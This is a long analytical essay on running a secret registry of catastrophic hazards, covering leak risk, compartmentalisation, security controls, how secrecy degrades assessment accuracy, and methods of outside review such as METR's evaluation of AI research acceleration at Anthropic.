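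Now suppose the custodian divides the store into ten compartments, each with ten entries and 20 readers. Each compartment has a 1 − exp(−20 × 0.0001 × 30), or 5.8 per cent, chance of leaking. The average loss falls to about six entries. The chance that at least one compartment leaks is still 45 per cent, because 200 people can still leak something. In most of those cases, though, the registry loses only ten entries.

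This assumes that each reader needs only one compartment and that nobody can open them all. The table shows what happens when those assumptions fail.

| Arrangement | Average entries lost | Chance of any leak | Chance of losing all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store with 200 readers | 45 | 45% | 45% |
| Ten compartments with 20 readers each | 6 | 45% | Almost zero |
| Ten compartments, with each reader in two | 11 | 45% | Almost zero |
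| Ten compartments with 20 readers each, plus 20 administrators who can open everything | 11 | 48% | 6% |

Adding twenty administrators with full access nearly doubles the average loss and brings back a real chance of losing everything. Snowden was an administrator when he began copying documents. A custodian could encrypt each compartment separately so that administrators can maintain the computers without being able to read the entries. Separate computers and keys also limit theft by hackers, who could take all ten compartments by breaking into a single shared server.

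The unknown leak rate affects the benefit of compartments much less than it affects the chance of a leak. At a *p* of 0.000004, the average loss is 2.4 entries from a single store and 0.24 from ten compartments. Compartments therefore reduce the average loss about tenfold at this low rate, compared with eightfold at the high one. This is a strong reason to use them, although they also make it harder for assessors to compare hazards.

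### Security controls and their costs

After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA drew up 40 measures to prevent another insider from doing the same. By June 2015, the deadline its director had set, it reported that it had completed 34. The Department of Defense Inspector General then audited seven of the measures that seemed most important. It reported in August 2016 that the NSA had carried out two effectively, two partly and three ineffectively. The agency had not reduced the number of people with special access to its systems, or fully introduced technology to monitor them. The auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

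The audit shows that a custodian shouldn't rely on its own staff to confirm that its controls are in place. The auditors checked only whether the controls existed and met their requirements, not how many leaks they prevented. Evidence on their effectiveness comes mostly from working out what would have stopped a particular leaker.

**Two-person access** means that nobody can open or copy certain material alone. The House committee concluded that requiring two people for transfers to removable media, along with a few other simple changes, would have greatly reduced what Snowden took or stopped him. That judgment is plausible but covers only one case, and the second person can also fail. Snowden persuaded several colleagues to give him their security credentials, and one later lost their clearance and resigned.

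If 200 readers each spend 50 hours a year with the entries, having a second person supervise every session takes 10,000 hours a year, or about five full-time jobs. The custodian could require supervision only for the top tier and for any copying. The supervisor should watch what the reader does without reading the entry, because anyone who reads it could leak it.

**Logging and monitoring** did not catch Snowden in time. The NSA recorded what users did on most of its workstations and had automatic alerts for attempts to remove data. But Snowden's job involved moving many files, so his bulk copying did not look abnormal, and he found a gap in the controls on removing data. When a colleague noticed that he was using an unusual amount of storage and asked why, he said he was downloading software updates, which fitted his job.

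Monitoring should work better in a small registry, where each reader has a specific task and needs only a few entries. An engineer approved to read one entry has no reason to open 30. The custodian can automatically block such requests and send unusual ones to someone who can check them against the approved task.

Even so, false alarms would greatly outnumber real leaks. Suppose that the 200 readers each open the registry 50 times a year and that the system wrongly flags 1 per cent of those sessions. Staff would have to investigate 100 false alarms a year. If *p* is 0.0001, the readers would produce one leak every 50 years on average, or one for every 5,000 false alarms. Staff could easily become careless, and honest readers might avoid unusual but useful searches for fear of an investigation. Blocking actions that nobody needs to take is more reliable than looking for suspicious behaviour.

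To prevent copying, the custodian can disable removable media and let people read sensitive entries only on a screen in a secure room. This makes it much harder to remove a large file or a whole collection, but it does little to protect a short idea, which a reader can remember. Readers would also have to travel and work without their usual software, and a defender may be unable to test a complicated design unless the custodian installs the right software in the room.

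Two of Grimes's three cases also support having an independent complaints route, as the OPCW leak did. Grimes recounts that Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the problems at the FBI laboratory, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over several years, but they ignored him. According to Dentith, whom Hagen quotes, Peter Buxtun went to the press about Tuskegee because managers did not take his worries seriously. In the third case, Snowden says he raised concerns with more than ten officials, but the House committee found no evidence of this. These cases do not prove that a better response would have prevented the leaks. But a complaints route places no burden on readers, and it might also reveal mistakes that the custodian needs to fix.

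## How secrecy affects the accuracy of hazard assessment

The rules that stop entries from leaking also keep out people who might notice that an entry is wrong. Assessors can miss a real hazard or record a false one, and a false entry may lead to needless restrictions on scientists.

### Why secret assessments can go wrong

Few people read a restricted entry, so its mistakes can go unnoticed. Suppose each expert who reads it has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a particular mistake. If 50 experts read it independently, the chance that they all miss the mistake is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. With five readers, it is 59 per cent. The real gap could be wider, because five people who passed the same vetting may share the same blind spots. It could also be narrower, because few published papers get 50 careful readers and a custodian can pay five readers to be thorough.

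Careful reading catches only some mistakes, and finding a faulty measurement usually requires repeating the experiment. Outside laboratories cannot repeat work whose methods they have never seen, and for the most dangerous technologies, the custodian would not want them to try. An early error can therefore stay in a registry for years.

Compartments can separate facts that need to be assessed together. If two facts reveal a hazard only in combination, and each is randomly assigned to one of ten compartments, they have a 10 per cent chance of sharing one. For three facts, the chance is 1 per cent. A custodian can improve those odds by grouping related material, but with a future technology it may not know which facts are related. The missing fact could also be reassuring. If one compartment describes the flaw in the invented door lock and another records that the maker has replaced the faulty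 part, people who read only the first will overestimate the danger.

People also tend to trust information more when it is secret. Travers and colleagues (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, ran three experiments on judgments about US foreign policy. In the first, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the third, participants rated a National Security Council document more highly when it was presented as secret, and they thought better of other people's decisions when these were based on secret information. The effect may be weaker among experienced officials. Even so, the entries in a registry's top tier would have the highest secrecy markings and the fewest people checking them.

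### Experiments on hidden profiles

In what psychologists call a "hidden profile", the facts that everyone in a group knows favour a poor choice, while the facts that favour the best choice are scattered among the members. The group can find the best choice only by pooling the scattered facts.

In the original experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), students read about three imaginary candidates for student president, then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A had the most good points. In some groups every member read the full profiles. In others each member read only part of them, though the four together had every fact. The table shows how one version of the experiment made A look worse than B.

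| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 8 good points, 4 neutral, 4 bad | 4 good points, 8 neutral, 4 bad |
| What each member read | 2 good points, 4 neutral, 4 bad | 4 good points, 5 neutral, 1 bad |

When everyone had the full profiles, 83 per cent of the 18 groups chose A. When the facts were split among members, only 18 per cent of the 38 groups did, although the researchers had warned the students that other members might know different things. Discussion did not help, and in the version shown above, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61 per cent beforehand to 75 per cent afterwards.

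Stasser and Titus explain this by saying that someone is more likely to mention a fact that four people know than a fact that only one person knows, and that people mostly bring up facts that support what they already think. Seven groups did choose A when the facts were split among their members, but each happened to start with at least two members who favoured A.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups talked much more about shared facts than unshared ones, and made better decisions when they covered more of the unshared facts. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had similarly found that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected the quality of decisions in groups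 of three that had to work out which of two professors was up for a teaching award.

Other experiments suggest that almost half of groups would fail even if their members shared every fact, because members judge new facts in light of their first preference. An assessor who has worked for months in one compartment might struggle to give fair weight to a fact from another.

These experiments mostly involved students making quick decisions about invented people, and experts with more time might do better. But the students were free to tell one another everything, whereas assessors working under need-to-know rules may not be allowed to share a crucial fact, or may not know who needs it.

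Discussion can also make a group's judgments more accurate. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes a forecasting tournament in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events. Working in a team that shared information and discussed its reasons was one of the main predictors of accuracy. Keeping hazard assessors in strict compartments would prevent much of that discussion.

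### Forecasts by US intelligence analysts and outsiders

Intelligence agencies provide the best evidence from real work, because their analysts use secret information and events later show whether they were right. From 2010 to 2020 the United States ran a prediction market on its classified network. People in a prediction market trade options that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents for an option that pays one dollar implies a 60 per cent chance. This market used points instead of money. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

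Seth Goldstein and colleagues compared the classified market with the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers had no access to classified material. Both groups forecast the same 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company Good Judgment, report that the project's best method was 34.7 per cent more accurate than the market.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Arb, 2022) found that much of talented amateurs' apparent advantage over analysts who could read secret files may have come from the way the forecasting project combined the amateurs' forecasts. The most accurate method gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 per cent. When Goldstein's team compared the analysts' prediction market with a market of outside forecasters, the two did about equally well.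 A simple average of the outsiders' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. The team also chose the most accurate method after the results were in, though several others came within 2 per cent of it.

The comparison shows that access to secrets gave the analysts no clear advantage on these questions, but it doesn't show that secrecy made them less accurate. The analysts chose which questions to answer and may have strayed outside their specialities, and their market had too few traders because only people with clearances could join. For a registry, the choice of questions matters most, because newspapers and public records contain a lot of evidence about elections and wars, while outsiders might know almost nothing about a hazard that someone has kept secret from the start.

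In a second study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the classified market with ordinary intelligence reports and concluded that the market was more accurate. The reports seldom gave numbers, so five analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, objected that the analysts had already written down their own forecasts, which probably influenced how they read the reports.

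Mandel compared the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where 0 is perfect. The market scored 0.188, the analysts' own first forecasts 0.194, and the forecasts they inferred from the reports 0.252. The five analysts, working alone, had nearly matched the market, so the reports' poor score may reflect how hard they were to turn into numbers. Since the market and the reports were both secret, the comparison cannot show whether openness would have helped, but it does show that readers can lose accuracy when interpreting a vague assessment. A registry entry that gives a hazard's probability as a number would avoid that problem.

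### The accuracy of Canadian intelligence

The strongest evidence for secret assessment comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. Internal versions of the analysts' reports gave these forecasts numerical probabilities. In 94 per cent of cases, the outcome was the one the analysts had judged more likely.

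The forecasts were also well calibrated, meaning that events the analysts considered 75 per cent likely happened about 75 per cent of the time. When the analysts erred, they were usually too cautious, especially on difficult questions and those that mattered most to policy. Their forecasts accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best forecasters in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts.

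Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was unclear, and another group because the analysts had used words such as "might" without a number. Counting either group as uncertain made the overall score only slightly worse. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, they examined 3,622 forecasts and scored the 2,013 whose wording they could translate into numbers. The analysts again did well, and this did not seem to be because the topics were easy.

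These studies show that people can make accurate forecasts in secret. They cannot show whether analysts working in the open would have done better or worse, because nobody outside the Canadian government answered the same questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability helped. Each analyst had to defend a forecast to a manager, and usually consulted other experts and officials while writing it. A small registry could copy these practices if its rules let enough people join the discussion.

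A registry could not easily get the same feedback as the Canadian forecasters. Most of their forecasts covered a year or less, so it was soon clear which were right. Suppose a registry gives each of 20 catastrophes a 0.1 per cent chance of happening in any year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 82 per cent if that estimate is right and 98 per cent if the true chance is ten times lower. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to show whether the estimate was right.

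Agencies often fail to check how accurate their forecasts are, even when they could. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why US intelligence made so little use of its prediction market. One interviewee thought only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited it. Sixty per cent blamed bureaucratic politics, 56 per cent a lack of interest in probabilities, and 48 per cent a failure to realise how accurate the market was. Many of these obstacles would also exist in an open organisation, but outsiders could check its forecasts.

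### Unsafe uranium at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, the US Army enriched uranium for the atomic bomb at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Most workers did not know what the plant was for. The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, described the result in his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*.

Another physicist, Emilio Segrè, visited the plant and saw that workers were storing uranium in a way that could accidentally start a chain reaction. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had concluded that they would never have that much in one place. They did not know that a far smaller amount is dangerous in water. The physicists at Los Alamos knew this, but they did not know how the plant stored its material.

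The Army was reluctant to explain the physics to the staff at Oak Ridge. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Feynman to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff understood the danger. The Army agreed to share the information, and once the engineers knew what to avoid, they redesigned the plant themselves.

Feynman told the story three decades later and liked a good anecdote. He thought the plant would have blown up, which is probably an exaggeration. A chain reaction of this kind at Oak Ridge in 1958 exposed eight workers to radiation, but all survived. Still, the case closely resembles a hidden profile. Each site had half of the evidence, and people at both could reasonably believe that the plant was safe until someone visited and combined the evidence.

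### The source on Iraq's mobile laboratories

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile laboratories for making them. The claim about the laboratories came mostly from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence was questioning. The Germans passed on reports of what he said but did not let the Americans interview him, so US analysts could not test his story by asking their own questions.

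Before the Iraq war, the Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 reports from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found in 2005 that the agency had not checked whether he was reliable. Only one American official had met him before the war, and that official had doubts. Some CIA officers also heard in late 2002 that he might be inventing his story. These warnings did not reach everyone who was using his reports, and in February 2003 the US secretary of state presented the mobile laboratories to the United Nations as fact. CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in 2004 and concluded that he had made up his story.

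A few other sources seemed to confirm his account. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already warned that one of them was a fabricator, but the estimate used that source's report anyway. A reader who saw two secret sources agree would reasonably have become more confident, without knowing that colleagues had rejected one source and doubted the other.

Secrecy was only one cause of the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes. Iraq had hidden such programmes before, including the nuclear programme that the IAEA missed, so analysts had reason to suspect it was doing so again. Many accepted weak evidence because it fitted what they expected. But the restrictions on access to the informant known as Curveball made it much harder for sceptics to share information, and the public could not examine him at all.

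One famous failure is weak evidence of how often secret assessments are wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, note that many scholars and officials think critics of US intelligence generalise too much from a handful of cases. They add that nobody can check whether this is true, because the agencies do not systematically score their estimates for accuracy.

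### The botulinum toxin that was less dangerous than it seemed

In 2013, researchers reported a supposed eighth type of botulinum toxin, called type H, but withheld its genetic sequence. Their two papers claimed that the sequence differed substantially from those of the seven known types and that the antidotes for those types did not work against the new toxin. Lewis and colleagues recount that when other laboratories received the bacteria that made the toxin, their results contradicted both claims.

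The journal had agreed to leave out the sequence because there was reportedly no antidote, which was the claim other scientists needed to check. The same could happen with any registry entry. If assessors overestimate a hazard, the custodian restricts it more tightly, and fewer people can discover the error.

Secrecy made the mistake harder to correct, though it probably did not cause it, since the laboratory could have made the same mistake in an open paper. Paul Keim, who had chaired the US advisory board during the bird flu dispute, wrote in a commentary on the later findings that scientists must let others counter potential harm, and that it is unethical to impede competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons. His warning does not prove that anyone did so in this case, but a custodian should watch for this motive, because a scientist who controls access to a restricted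 hazard can decide which competitors get to study it.

### A dispute among biosecurity researchers

People in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, fund and carry out research on biological catastrophes. Some of them complain that caution about information hazards protects weak arguments. Junior researchers learn to defer to senior researchers without hearing their reasons, and senior researchers disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss. One researcher said that many newcomers fixate on a small set of approved ideas and ignore other promising defences.

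Protective equipment is one of the critics' examples. Powered respirators for 1 per cent of the world's population, at $500 each, would cost about $40 billion, and the respirators would last around five years. To justify that spending, advocates have to explain which threats would defeat cheaper equipment, but they are reluctant to share those details. Another critic said that outsiders become suspicious when policy advocates cannot fully explain their reasoning.

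A grantmaker at Effective Giving, which funds this work, replied that information hazards were only one reason funders publish little. Writing also takes time, and funders worry about public relations and their relationships with donors. The grantmaker thought these obstacles would be easier to overcome than the information hazards. Researchers could, for example, openly debate how best to maintain the norm against biological weapons without describing any particular threat.

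Both sides accept that some details should stay secret. The critics rely on their own experience and do not name a bad decision that open debate would have prevented, so their complaint is weak evidence about how often secrecy causes mistakes. They are more convincing about the problem outsiders face: if someone says an argument is too dangerous to share, outsiders cannot tell whether it is strong or weak. The grantmaker's reply suggests a useful test for a registry, which is that the custodian should be able to identify the hazardous part of an argument and publish the rest.

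### The errors that secrecy makes likelier

The Canadian results suggest that experienced analysts can estimate ordinary, short-term risks accurately in secret. A registry would contain rarer and more speculative dangers, and its most likely error is a false alarm that nobody corrects.

Suppose assessors consider 100 possible hazards, of which five are real. They recognise 80 per cent of the real ones and wrongly accept 10 per cent of the rest. On average, the registry then holds four real hazards and 9.5 false ones, so about 70 per cent of its entries are false. If an independent team with the same error rates rechecked every entry, an average of 3.2 real hazards and about one false one would remain. In open science, other researchers do some of this rechecking without being asked, but the custodian of a secret registry has to arrange it. The recheck would also reject some real hazards,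 so a custodian should not delete an entry about a possible catastrophe after a single negative result.

Secrecy also gives assessors an incentive to overstate hazards. They can expect blame if they dismiss a hazard that turns out to be real, while few people would ever learn that a secret entry was exaggerated. Outsiders can still report a hazard that the registry has missed, but they cannot correct an entry they have never seen.

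Secrecy can also hide real dangers when the evidence is split between people who are not allowed to compare it, as happened at Oak Ridge. Outsiders are less likely to find these hazards because they have none of the evidence. A registry with strict compartments is therefore likely to exaggerate some of the hazards it records and to miss some that depend on facts in different compartments.

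## Checking an assessment that few people may read

A custodian can look for false alarms and missed hazards without opening the registry to everyone. Governments and companies already let selected people check assessments that the public cannot read in full, and a registry could draw on their experience to choose its own checks.

### The US bioterrorism risk assessment

A presidential directive requires the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the risk of bioterrorism every two years. Its first assessment, completed in 2006, covered 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, a diagram that splits an attack into steps and gives a probability to each branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that attack, and multiplying the result by the expected casualties gives the attack's contribution to the risk. Officials can then rank the agents by adding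 up the contributions for each one.

DHS paid the National Research Council to review the work, as the contract notice in the Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* shows. The final review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found needlessly complicated probability models, more detail than the data could support, and mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. The committee unanimously concluded that DHS should not base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected these faults.

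The committee also objected that the model did not treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries. For example, suppose a burglar has a 60 per cent chance of trying the door and a 40 per cent chance of trying the window, and succeeds half the time at either. If a successful burglary costs £10,000, the expected loss is £5,000. The owner then fits a door lock that nobody can open. An event tree with fixed probabilities puts the new expected loss at £2,000, because the chance of trying the door stays at 60 per cent. But a burglar who notices the lock will try the window instead, so the expected loss will still be £5,000.

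Anyone who understands event trees can spot this fault without knowing which agents DHS ranked highest. Reviewers can find many other mathematical mistakes without seeing the inputs, so a custodian has good reason to publish its method even if it keeps the inputs secret.

The reviewers could not make DHS fix anything. DHS received a draft of the report in January 2008 to check it for sensitive information, and prepared a technical response before the report came out on 26 September (DHS, 2008). In its public statement, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, which left DHS to decide which ones qualified. A registry's custodian should have to answer each recommendation by a fixed date, and someone else should judge the answers.

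### The UK's secret and public risk registers

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and has published a version of it, the National Risk Register, since 2008. Each department writes scenarios for the risks it is responsible for, and the Cabinet Office coordinates the work. Officials score each scenario for likelihood and impact and plot it on a grid.

In December 2021 a House of Lords committee criticised the system as too secretive, because local emergency planners, businesses and outside experts could not properly use or challenge an assessment they had not seen. The committee also thought the two-year horizon was too short and that the grid drew attention away from unlikely but extreme risks. It wanted the government to publish the contents unless there was a security reason not to.

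In 2022 the government changed its method, consulting more outside experts and extending the horizon to five years for accidents and natural hazards. It kept the two-year horizon for deliberate attacks. The 2023 register described 89 risks and included much more of the classified material than earlier editions, though it left out or generalised some sensitive details. The government has since moved from a fixed cycle to continuous updates.

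Publishing an assessment does not guarantee that anyone will correct its mistakes. The 2017 register suggested that an outbreak of a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people in Britain. The figure was public, but it stayed in the register, and COVID-19 went on to kill more than 200,000 people there. The public inquiry into the pandemic found in 2024 that planners had focused too much on flu. It recommended regular use of red teams, which are groups from outside the planning process who are asked to challenge it.

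### Peer review between nuclear weapons laboratories

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since September 1992. Instead, the directors of three national laboratories report each year on whether the weapons are still safe and reliable and whether a test is needed. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and scientists at each review the other's weapons. The law also requires the laboratories to use red teams to challenge the annual assessments.

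This gives a secret assessment something close to ordinary scientific criticism. The reviewers have the necessary clearances, use their own computer models and have a professional reason to find a rival's mistakes. Sandia, which engineers most of the non-nuclear parts, has no such rival, and a National Academies committee warned in 2015 that this made its peer review harder.

Outsiders sometimes check the laboratories' work too. In 2006 JASON, a group of academic scientists with clearances, reviewed the laboratories' estimates of how long the plutonium cores of warheads would last. In its public summary, JASON agreed that most types would last at least a century and identified some that needed more work. Readers could learn the conclusion and its limits without seeing a weapon design.

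However, Los Alamos and Livermore rely on many of the same old test results, and neither can run a new full-scale test. If those results are misleading, both laboratories could make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between groups with separate data.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews with staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used the company's models for free.

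METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Readers can examine part of the case for this estimate. Scores on a combined measure of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. But METR also relied on evidence it could not publish, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The redactions included estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research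 down.

METR kept control of its conclusions. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended on the missing material, so readers can at least tell which conclusions they are taking on trust. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had stricter terms, under which Anthropic could have vetoed it entirely. Anthropic made no redactions to that review, but if a custodian can veto reviews, outsiders will not know how many unfavourable ones it has suppressed.

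METR was able to compare what Anthropic had written privately with what it had told the public. In August, the company's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A registry's reviewers should likewise compare each public summary with the restricted entry, since an accurate summary can still leave out the doubts.

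METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and unsuitable questions. But METR's independence has limits. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and improving capabilities. One METR team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

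The redactions soon led to a dispute with the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked for the full report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that reasons against publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the American writer Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Congress should subpoena the evidence.

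Byrne's distinction is useful for a registry. Secrecy from the public doesn't require secrecy from every overseer, although each new reader increases the risk of a leak. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on evaluators' opaque judgment, especially when the science is young and has no settled methods. Future catastrophic technologies have the same problem, so an outside reviewer's approval should count for less when nobody can see the reasoning behind it.

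| Assessment | Who makes it | Who checks it | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bioterrorism risks | DHS | A National Research Council committee | The committee's criticisms |
| UK national risks | Government departments | Selected experts, then Parliament and the public for the published part | A register without the most sensitive details |
| US nuclear weapons | The laboratory responsible for each weapon | The other design laboratory and red teams | Occasional summaries |
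| AI acceleration at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | METR's conclusions and some of its evidence |

### Publishing the method and restricting the inputs

A custodian can publish its definitions, scoring rules and computer code without publishing its entries. It should add a set of invented hazards so that outsiders can run the code and check the results. The burglar example would be enough to show that a model ignores an attacker's ability to change plans.

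The real probabilities, technical details and names of hazards would stay restricted. Some methods also need editing, because readers who see a question about a particular laboratory technique can infer that the assessors are worried about it. The custodian can publish a general question and keep the specific one in the restricted file.

The custodian can then publish a short account of what the assessment concluded and what the public version leaves out. METR's table of what it could and could not discuss is a good example. But the custodian should not make the final decision on redactions, because it could use them to hide its own mistakes. It should justify each one to an independent reviewer who has read the full text.

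### Using two teams to estimate missed hazards

Two teams that work separately can catch each other's mistakes and also estimate how many hazards neither has found. Suppose team A lists 40 hazards and team B lists 30, with 20 on both lists. Team B has found half of team A's hazards. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 30 hazards are about half of the total, so the total is about 60:

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

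The two lists contain 50 different hazards (40 + 30 − 20), so about ten others are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, allowing for chance alone, the true total could be anywhere from about 50 to 70.

The calculation assumes that team B is no more likely to find a hazard if team A has found it. Teams with the same training break this assumption because they notice the same things. Suppose there are 100 hazards, of which 60 are familiar to biologists and 40 require knowledge of materials science. Two teams of biologists could produce the lists above. They would still estimate a total of 60 and conclude that they had missed ten hazards, when they had missed 50.

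The estimate can be too low even when both teams could find every hazard. Suppose each team has a 70 per cent chance of finding each of 50 easy hazards and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. On average, each team lists 40 hazards, and 25 appear on both lists. The formula gives 40 × 40 ÷ 25, or 64, but the true total is 100.

More generally, let *N* be the true total, *a* and *b* the two teams' average chances of finding a hazard, and *c* the covariance between their successes (how far they tend to find the same hazards). The expected overlap is *N*(*ab* + *c*), so the estimate is roughly *N* ÷ (1 + *c*/(*ab*)), which is too low when *c* is above zero. In the last example, *a* and *b* are both 0.4 and *c* is 0.09, which again gives 64.

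Other mistakes make the estimated total too large. Teams that divide the subject between them will have little overlap, which inflates the estimate. False hazards that appear on only one list also inflate it. If five of the hazards that only team A listed were false, and five of those that only team B listed, the corrected estimate would be 35 × 25 ÷ 20, or about 44. The teams would then have found 40 real hazards and missed about four.

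The custodian should therefore recruit teams from different fields, give them the same scope and stop them from comparing notes until they finish. Two teams that search with the same AI model will share its blind spots, so they should use different models or do part of the search without one. Someone outside both teams can match the lists, since the teams may describe the same hazard in different words. Even then, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

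### Admitting outside reviewers and planting errors

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should be expert and independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they assess. A registry's reviewers should meet similar conditions. They should also have guaranteed funding and a fixed term, so that they do not lose their access for writing a critical review.

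Reviewers can leak or lose what they read. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March. It also reported that attackers probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A registry can avoid creating another target by having reviewers work on its own secure system. At a leak rate of 0.0001 per person per year, ten reviewers would add about a 3 per cent chance of a leak over 30 years, which seems acceptable in return for outside criticism.

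Planted errors test whether reviewers are reading carefully. Someone outside the review team puts known mistakes into a copy of the files, such as a misplaced decimal point or a source that does not support the claim. Suppose that person plants 20 errors and the reviewers find 14 of them, along with 21 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have caught 70 per cent of them, which means the files contained about 30 genuine errors and about nine remain.

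With only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent, so about three to 25 errors could remain. The estimate of remaining errors is also likely to be too low, because reviewers usually spot an invented slip more easily than a mistaken assumption that the whole field shares. For a harder test, the custodian can disguise an old hazard that turned out to be false and see whether the reviewers reject it. The custodian should keep the altered copy apart from the real registry and destroy it afterwards, so that nobody acts on a planted error.

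### Scoring forecasts and recording dissent

A registry can test its assessors' accuracy without waiting for a catastrophe by having them forecast smaller events that affect the danger. They might estimate the chance that a technique will fall below a certain price within a year, that another laboratory will publish a result, or that a defence will pass a test. Five such questions a year for each of 40 entries would produce 200 forecasts.

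The custodian can score forecasts of prices and publications by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, as Mandel did for intelligence forecasts. If an event happens, an assessor who gave it a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09, and one who gave it 20 per cent scores 0.64. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25, so an assessor with a higher average would have done better by doing that. The custodian can publish average scores without naming any hazard. Good scores on prices and publications do not prove that an assessor can judge the chance of a catastrophe, but poor ones are a reason to check the assessor's other estimates.

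Assessors should write down their own estimates before they discuss an entry, and the entry should keep every estimate. If three assessors put a hazard's probability at 1, 2 and 20 per cent, the average is about 8 per cent, which none of them believes. The assessor who said 20 per cent may know something the others do not. Brinsa notes that METR's team was not unanimous about its main conclusion, and a reader who knows that will treat the estimate with more care.

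A dissenter should also record what evidence would change their mind. In the door lock example, one assessor might think burglars cannot use the flaw because the tool they need is too rare. If shops start selling the tool, the custodian will know which judgment to reopen, even if that assessor has left.

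## Using a hazard list without showing it

Reviewers have to read an entry to check it, but suppliers can refuse dangerous orders without reading the list, as in the earlier example of DNA synthesis. Many DNA companies compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms before making it. If part of the order matches, they check whether the customer has a legitimate use for it and refuse the order if not.

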